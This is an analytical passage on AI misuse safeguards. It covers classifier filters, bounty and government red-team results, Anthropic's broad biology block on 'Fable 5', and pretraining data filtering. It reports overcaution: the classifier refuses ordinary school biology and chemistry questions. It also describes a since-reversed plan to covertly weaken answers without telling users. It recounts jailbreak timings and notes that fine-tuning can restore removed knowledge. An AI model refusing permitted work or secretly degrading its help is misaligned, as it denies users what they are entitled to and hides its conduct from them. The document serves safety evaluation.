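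The 2026 successor screens every conversation with a *linear probe*, a small calculation on the numbers that the model already produces while it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the scores from both. For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which measures what a filter would block without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed.

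Paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system. They found one serious flaw, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Nobody found a way to get answers to all eight. The table compares the system with the ones the researchers tried earlier.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts by testers | Real requests refused |
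|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One check on question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to verify. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design in this comparison to 0.05% with the new system. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, but that is measured from a rate of 0.38%. The evidence that the new system is harder to beat is encouraging but limited. If it were no better than the older design, and each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious flaw.

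A bounty can also miss what better-equipped attackers would find. In the two-stage system without the probe, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### How long government testers need

Skilled testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have got past the filters of every leading AI system they have examined. The time they needed is more informative, because it shows who could do the same. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack on the earlier model that worked across requests for help with biological misuse. Experts needed more than seven hours to find one for the later model. AISI expects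 a novice would take far longer.

Progress has been uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with simple, publicly available attacks, and a model with strong protection in biology was often much easier to break in other subjects. More capable models were not reliably safer. In results from a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences. So a good result from one company is no reason to trust another company's filter, or even the same company's filter in a different subject.

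In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* safety document says the company released the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini.

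The seven-hour result in 2025 came from a test on biology, which companies defend most heavily. The six-hour result in 2026 came from a test on cybersecurity, where attack and defence look much more alike, so the lower figure doesn't mean that filters stopped improving. Still, six hours is less than one working day for an expert. A filter of that quality will stop most amateurs but probably not a well-funded criminal group. Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of safety, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

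### Evidence that would justify relying on a filter

Before relying on a filter, a developer should have people outside the company attack it. OpenAI spent six months on safety measures for GPT-4, and users got past them within 24 hours of its release, as Clifford recounts. Outsiders need enough time and money to act like serious attackers, and they should test the whole product as well as the classifier. In the 2025 bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for a moment after the classifier had flagged it.

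The testers and the developer also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have broken Fable 5's protections, while Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Scoring the gain over existing tools is sound because it measures marginal harm. But a company that grades its own failures has a reason to be lenient, so an outside body should assign the score.

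Developers should measure error rates on real traffic, since a filter that rarely errs on test questions may err often on what people actually ask. A shadow deployment gives a good estimate of how many requests the filter would block, and reviewers can read a sample of those to see how many were harmless. A shadow deployment is a poor way to measure misses, because harmful requests are so rare among those that pass. With the middle setting in the example above, about 9.9 million requests pass and five of them are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly two million, on average, to find one. Developers have to estimate misses mainly from deliberate attacks and from investigating any harm they learn about.

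As with face recognition, a filter's average error rate can be low even when most of the errors fall on one group. Suppose that 50,000 of 10 million requests are about chemistry, and that all 5,000 wrongly blocked requests are among them. The average error rate is only 0.05%, but the filter wrongly blocks one chemistry request in ten. This worry is realistic because Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. Their 0.05% is not broken down by profession. A developer could publish separate rates for chemists, nurses, security testers and students.

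After release, the developer should monitor whole accounts for misuse that the filter let through. If each harmless request has a 1% chance of being flagged, an ordinary user will almost never get five flags in ten requests. A toxicologist easily might, so the developer should find out what the person does for a living before banning them.

The developer also has to fix a filter's flaws quickly, because a bypass that stays open can spread. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and the US government restricted exports of the model on 12 June. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it flags harmless requests during routine coding more often than before. Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone when the restrictions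 took effect, so the case doesn't show how much harm the bypass would have done if users had kept access during those 18 days. Anthropic says the harm would have been small because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

Anthropic also reports that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would be more persuasive if CAISI had said so itself and given numbers. Outsiders should retest a filter after each repair, as the UK institute tried to do with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes repeated testing in which government teams found weaknesses and the company used the results to improve its filters.

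### How many misses are tolerable

No filter is perfect, but an imperfect filter can still be useful, just as door locks are useful although burglars can pick them. Testing a filter is worthwhile because how many misses a developer can tolerate depends on how bad one miss is. Some might argue that developers should remove a dangerous capability because every filter so far has eventually failed, but removal can fail too. OpenAI's blanket refusal to identify faces worked on a little over 98% of test requests.

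Suppose each legitimate request in the earlier example is worth $1. With the middle setting, users keep about $9.9 million of benefit and five harmful requests get through. Filtering is better than removal if each miss does less than about $2 million of marginal harm on average. A scam email or a piece of simple malware usually does much less. For such misuse, demanding a perfect filter would cost users millions of dollars to prevent a few thousand dollars of damage. Clifford even suggests that some existing safeguards may not be worth the burden they place on users.

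If each miss instead has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million per miss, or $500 million for the five misses. Filtering would then be better than removal only if the filter missed fewer than about one harmful request in 1,000.

Showing that a filter is that good would be difficult. To be 95% confident of a miss rate below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss, and those attacks would have to resemble future ones that testers haven't seen. The objection is therefore strongest where one successful attack could kill many people. Anthropic gave the possibility of catastrophe as its reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

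## When useful and harmful work look alike: biology and chemistry

Separability, the ease of telling harmful uses from useful ones, limits how much training and testing can improve any filter. Some harmful requests read exactly like useful ones. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner type the same question, a filter that checks only the question has to allow both or block both.

### How overlap limits a filter

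The table describes a hypothetical biology assistant that gets three kinds of request. Its classifier sorts them without error, but requests of the same kind give no sign of which users mean harm.

| Kind of request | Share of the benefit | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| School and health questions | 70% | 1% |
| Professional research | 29.5% | 59% |
| Open requests for help with weapons | 0.5% | 40% |

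A developer that blocks only open requests for weapons help loses 0.5% of the benefit (a) and misses 60% of the harm (m). If it also blocks professional research, it loses 30% of the benefit and misses 1% of the harm, so a and m total 31%, the lowest possible in this case. A better classifier wouldn't lower that total, because this one already sorts requests perfectly. If each kind of request accounted for the same share of the harm as of the benefit, the total could not fall below 100%, and no filter would be worth using.

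Blocking research gives up 29.5% of the benefit to prevent 59% of the harm, so it is worthwhile when the total harm is more than half the total benefit. Blocking school and health questions as well gives up another 70% of the benefit to prevent the last 1% of the harm. That makes sense only if the total harm is more than 70 times the total benefit, or if the developer's classifier can't yet distinguish school questions from research questions.

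To get below 31%, the developer has to learn something that isn't in the request, such as what else the user has asked or where they work.

### A drug-design program turned around

Drug designers predict which molecules are poisonous in order to avoid them, and the same predictions could help someone who wants a poison. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, had built MegaSyn, a program that invents candidate molecules and scores them, adding points for a likely effect on a disease and subtracting points for likely toxicity. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces the 2022 article that he, Fabio Urbina and two arms-control specialists wrote about what happened when a Swiss conference asked the company to speak about misuse. The idea of misuse had "never previously struck" them.

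The researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In less than six hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Urbina as saying that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not that the particular molecules are toxic. A new molecule predicted to be poisonous may turn out to be harmless or too hard to make, and the known weapons on the list were already in public databases, which is how the researchers recognised them. The count of 40,000 is therefore a poor guide to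 how much additional harm the program makes possible.

A would-be poisoner would still need someone to make the substance. In King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order and called the area "poorly regulated". If those companies screened their orders well, developers would have less reason to restrict the software.

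The researchers didn't propose removing toxicity prediction. Without it, drug companies would be worse at rejecting dangerous candidates before they reach patients. They suggested that developers offer their models through an online interface, where the owner can control their use, and share code and data only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone designing poisons, and better ethical training for science students. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* adds an industry code of conduct, and Ekins's later recommendations include a waiting list for access.

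Most of these proposals concern who uses the software and who monitors it. None depends on identifying harmful molecules, which is appropriate because a chemist may have a good reason to study a toxic one. An online interface would let the owner see that a customer had set the software to reward toxicity and ask why. But it protects only tools that people can't run themselves, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes machine learning in chemistry as increasingly open to anyone with a computer and basic coding skills.

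### Live vaccines and snake venom

Laboratory biology has the same overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it has trouble telling beneficial biology from harmful biology. It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research.

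The purpose of the work may become clearer over a whole project. A vaccine maker goes on to weaken the pathogen and test for immunity, which someone building a weapon doesn't need to do. A developer that could follow the work for months would have a better chance of telling the two projects apart than one that judges a single question. But an attacker can ask the AI only about the ambiguous steps and do the rest elsewhere.

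### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved users. Until then the company had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. For the time being, it would pass most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user each time.

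Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model predicted how a genetic change would affect the way the virus's outer shell assembles. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. However, Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls well short of showing that the model could design a working virus.

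In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic treats both as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It considers the judgement about new weapons much less clear than it was for earlier models, and concludes that Mythos 5 could significantly help a well-resourced attacker if it had no safeguards.

Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion. In the guest blog post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that readers can't see the questions, the model's answers or the grading behind the biological tests. The biologist also lists apparent mistakes in a biology benchmark that Anthropic did release, but that benchmark measures research skill, so its errors are weak evidence about the weapons tests. The complaint about secrecy is more serious, because H in this case rests largely on tests that the developer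 designed and graded. Publishing every detail could help attackers, but independent biologists could examine the tests in confidence and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic said in August that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Its early data showed no fallback of any kind in more than 95% of sessions, so a delay would have kept the new model from everyone because of requests that came up in a small minority of sessions.

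Falling back to an older model also served users better than refusing their questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports results from the testing company Vals AI on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when the older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 56% when each block counted as a failure. For questions like these, users lost little by getting the older model's answer.

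Researchers lose most from a fallback to a weaker model in advanced research, where the new model is furthest ahead, and attackers presumably do too. When Anthropic's own scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, they preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Sending a request to a weaker model is milder than refusing it, but it doesn't separate the vaccine researcher from the attacker, because both get the same weaker help.

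### What the block cost ordinary users

The day after Fable 5 launched, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model was refusing harmless questions from customers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes sessions that stopped mid-task and quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". In September, Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

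*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, tried to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless questions. The testers gave Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
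| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about why infrared spectroscopy is useful. In this setup, a student whose question was blocked would have got an error message instead of an answer from a weaker model.

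The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many questions the testers took from each subject. Across high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, the classifier blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%. The questions came from exams rather than from a sample of what people ask, and the testers used the first 15 in each subject instead of choosing at random. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for a subject could be about 80% even if the classifier blocked all of them. The testers also ran the test only once, on a classifier that Anthropic could change at any time.

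The testers emphasise that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, a subject they expected it to target. A gap as large as 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence for that claim. But a narrow filter would let school biology through and stop virology, and the classifier plainly wasn't doing that. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology questions, so the small test doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

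### Limits that users could not see

These testers could count blocks because each one produced a visible error. Anthropic designed another of Fable 5's launch restrictions so that users wouldn't notice it.

This restriction covered requests for help building the most advanced AI models, such as help with training infrastructure. Anthropic was concerned that Claude would speed up other developers whose systems posed similar risks but might lack similar safeguards. Willison (2026), a software weblog, preserves the system card's original wording. Fable 5 would answer such a request itself, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

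Researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, feared it would weaken help for people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The company reversed course the day after launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did.

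In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and expected very few false positives. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that more legitimate users would encounter false positives while it refined the classifiers.

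But because Anthropic hid the limits, nobody outside the company could measure how much they hindered useful work, check the figure of 0.03%, or find out whether Neyshabur's cancer researchers were among those affected. A weakened answer can also do more damage than a refusal. A researcher who gets bad advice about an experiment may abandon a good idea, whereas one who sees a notice can ask a colleague or use another model. A developer can keep the workings of a classifier secret, as Anderljung and Hazell advise, and still tell people when it has blocked them.

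The notice has to appear where people will see it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a switch to the older model appeared in a separate log and not in the answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes testers searching those logs to find out which model they had measured. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of cases. Anyone who overlooked the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work, and might have concluded that the safeguards had no downside for users.

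### The revision of August 2026

On 6 August Anthropic narrowed the biology block. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

People could now use Fable 5 to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and health professionals could use it for more clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

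The company stopped blocking most of the first row of the invented table and kept blocking the second. The change took about eight weeks, and nobody could use Fable 5 for 18 days of that time. Questions about giraffes and blood tests were always separable from weapons work, but the launch classifier was too crude to separate them.

The 85% figure has two possible meanings. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology fallbacks in general. This meant that if people kept asking the same sorts of questions, the new classifier would allow at least 85 of every 100 requests that the launch classifier blocked. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applied the figure to "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". The later wording better fits the experience of a drug designer, who may have noticed no change.

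The benefit also varied by product. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* shows that the company updated its own apps and developer platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. In the apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker model automatically. Software companies that connect to Fable 5 through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. A nurse using a hospital's own software might therefore get no answer to a question that Opus would answer for a colleague using the Claude app. The 85% figure covers all Anthropic's products together, so it doesn't show how much any one of them improved.

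### What fewer fallbacks do not show

Anthropic checked that the revised classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't report how often the classifier misses such requests. We can't work that out from the number of fallbacks. Suppose people send 100 dangerous requests in a period when the classifier blocks a million harmless ones. If the classifier used to miss one dangerous request and now misses five, the miss rate m has risen from 1% to 5%, but the number of fallbacks has fallen by only four.

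The number of fallbacks would drop if the classifier had become better at recognising harmless biology or if Anthropic had merely set it to block less. Anthropic describes some of both, saying that the classifier now discerns subtle differences better and showing a smaller safety margin in its diagram. To tell whether reducing the margin was worthwhile, outsiders would need results for the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

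Anthropic's false positive rate needs just as much care to interpret. The help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest rates as of September. But Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the classifier's rules, and those rules cover dual-use research. If a toxicologist asks a legitimate question about a poison and gets sent to Opus, the classifier has worked as intended, so the block doesn't count as an error even though the toxicologist has lost the better model. A filter can therefore have a low false positive rate by Anthropic's definition while professional biologists lose nearly all of the better model's benefit.

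Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, so legitimate researchers can pay for both a blocked question and the weaker model's answer. Anthropic says these charges help disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in categories with more false positives.

The number of blocked requests also understates the disruption. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, it may fall back again while the original question is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. A hospital administrator who uploads a report that mentions a virus could lose the better model for an afternoon of budget work, and the records would show only one fallback.

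### Fable 5.2 and the position of chemistry

Fable 5.2, released in November, brought no clear change for biologists. Anthropic's help page has the same rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and says a "large fraction" of dual-use biology requests may go to a weaker model. Anthropic still doesn't recommend any of the three for professional biology research or drug development. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also says the company routes many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models.

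Chemistry has had less attention than biology. Anthropic grouped the two at launch and still sends blocked requests in both subjects to Opus 5. But the help page gives virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples of restricted subjects and doesn't cover chemistry separately. A chemistry teacher can't tell from that list whether the infrared spectroscopy question would now pass. The announcements of the 85% cut don't help either, because they refer to biology and medicine.

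MegaSyn was used for two of the listed subjects, toxicology and drug design. The rule would probably stop someone from using Fable to look for poisons, but it would also stop a company from using it to keep poisons out of its medicines.

### Blocking broadly first and narrowing later

Anthropic's policy was to block far more than it thought necessary, release the model, and narrow the block as its classifiers improved. The main argument for this is that a developer can lift an unnecessary block later but can't reverse an epidemic. A student whose question about natural selection was answered by Opus 4.8 instead of the new model also lost little, since Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best general model until the day before. The policy also let programmers and lawyers use the new model without waiting for the classifiers to improve.

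A broad block also gives the developer information that it wouldn't get by holding the model back. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so its staff could see which harmless questions real people were asking. Staff who write examples before launch might not think of some of these questions, such as ones about giraffes.

No direct evidence shows how much harm the block prevented. The public record would look the same if it had stopped nobody dangerous. The case for the block therefore depends on the risk estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. The case for blocking is also weaker when harms are common and limited. If a request could cause at most a few thousand dollars of damage, the developer could start with a narrow filter, watch for abuse and tighten the filter as needed.

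The company that chooses between a broad block and a delay also has a financial interest in the choice. Goldman reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after it filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. An immediate launch let Anthropic start selling the model, while the crude classifier mainly hindered biologists. Most users gained from the launch too, so the company's interest doesn't refute the argument for launching. But a company in that position may put too little effort into narrowing a block once the model is on sale, because most customers rarely run into the biology classifier and have little reason to complain about it.

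Whether the restriction is temporary depends on what it covers. Anthropic unblocked school and health questions within two months because it could describe them in writing and train a classifier to recognise them. It was still blocking professional research six months and two further releases after launch. Better classifiers may let it unblock some of this research, such as work on harmless plants, but they can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project if both involve the same request. For that part of biology, a promise to narrow the filter later amounts to class removal with no end date. A developer could make the promise more credible by publishing a review date and the evidence that would lead it to loosen or keep the block.

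As models improve, keeping a whole subject blocked also withholds more from legitimate researchers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic still blocks molecular design for general users, so biologists with ordinary accounts can't use the model for this work. The potential harm may be rising as well, which makes it hard to justify simply lifting the block. Anthropic has instead begun giving vetted researchers access through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

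## Removing a capability in training

Anthropic could narrow its biology block within eight weeks because people can use Fable 5 only through services that run the company's classifiers. Someone who has a copy of an open-weight model can run it without such safeguards.

Researchers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called *unlearning*, but it tends to suppress the knowledge without destroying it. According to *Deep Ignorance*, defences added after training consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the model's parameters. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has a reason to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge at all.

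### How developers filter training data

The developer first has to define the subject to remove. Researchers usually work with a stand-in, because a collection of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Many use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge related to weapons. *Deep Ignorance* started from 24,453 biology papers that accompany those questions.

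The next step is to score the documents. A training set can contain hundreds of millions of them, so the method has to use little computation per document. For *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers made a blocklist of technical terms that a language model had picked out from the papers. A text search cleared every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier could then judge the rest. Even when the researchers used both checks throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

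The developer must also choose a cut-off. The researchers lost 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training when they discarded everything the blocklist flagged, but only 0.94% when they discarded just the documents the classifier rated more likely harmful than not. The classifier therefore rated about nine in ten of the flagged documents as probably harmless.

Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered data and another on unfiltered data, and tests both. The tests should cover the removed subject, closely related subjects and unrelated ones. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, trained its two models on the same number of documents, so that the filtered one couldn't do worse merely because it had less data.

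A classifier that scores well in tests may still filter training data poorly. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising weapons-related text, using documents that an AI had written for the purpose. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate method, but it cost too much to run on the whole training set. When they combined it with a smaller classifier in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the AI-written ones.

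### Two experiments with weapons-related text

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Their strict filter discarded every document that the blocklist flagged. The milder filter did the same in the main stage of training, but also used the classifier in a shorter final stage, which contained more specialised text.

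| Training data | Documents removed, main and final stage | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 8.4% and 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 8.4% and 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%. The filtered models did little or no better than that when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. When they could compare the options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may be test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. The researchers dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have survived.

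The strict filter had no clear advantage over the milder one. It discarded nearly twice as many final-stage documents, and the model trained with it scored slightly worse on general knowledge. Students and biologists would probably lose more than that score suggests, because most of the test's 57 subjects have nothing to do with biology. The researchers' finding of no observed damage applies to unrelated abilities.

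To test how much fine-tuning the removal could withstand, the researchers trained the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text revived the suppressed knowledge in a model that the researchers had protected after training, but not in the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

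A barrier of 10,000 training steps is low for someone who wants to restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one such run at about $50 in rented computing time. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, but expects the scarcity of good data to be the real obstacle, since making the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000. That is reasonable to expect for knowledge that only a few experts could assemble, but not for anything in public databases.

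The Anthropic study had a weaker result. Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model, whose exact size Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Since the unfiltered model did barely better than guessing, the experiment is weak evidence about models with extensive knowledge of the subject.

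At that cut-off, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in harmless chemistry and biology, or in prose and code. Stricter cut-offs mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology. They did not determine how much of the removed knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard an entire article on food hygiene, even if only one paragraph discusses bacteria. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the relevant tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model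 to predict them. In another, they replaced each of those tokens with a blank marker.

Token filtering removed more medical capability than document filtering. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on questions from medical exams, but they were only slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. For the same loss of medical capability, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering at every level the researchers tested.

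Token removal was also harder to undo. For the largest models, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning to reverse it as to reverse a leading unlearning method. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models, subjects and rival defences, so it isn't clear which figure a developer should expect.

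A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and the version with blank markers declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a developer that filters whole documents could end up with more false positives after adding refusals.

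### Viruses missing from biological models

The first step, defining the subject, is easier for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences, because databases record which organism each sequence comes from. Evo 2, an openly released model from the Arc Institute, was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out viruses that infect *eukaryotes* (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi).

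The developers excluded pathogens from the model's training data because they were giving the model away. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as saying that they didn't want to "disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* adds that the developers checked that the model gave no productive answers about the excluded pathogens.

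This class removal was fairly broad, since it took out viruses that infect tomatoes as well as those that infect people. Black and colleagues point out that limiting what these models can do with viruses may also hold back vaccine design, which matters most when an epidemic has begun. The developers kept viruses that infect only bacteria, and work on these has continued. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that Arc Institute scientists had used AI to design new ones, which pose no threat to humans.

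At release, Evo 2 was poor at predictions about human viruses. But Black and colleagues recovered part of the missing ability by training the model further, though it still did worse than an existing specialised tool on the task they tested. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that current data filtering "may not be particularly effective" by itself.

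Nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 without the exclusion, so these studies couldn't show how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK institute, made that comparison with protein models. They trained pairs with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt predictions about viral proteins and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged, and the gap widened with size. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. Filtered models got only 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins.

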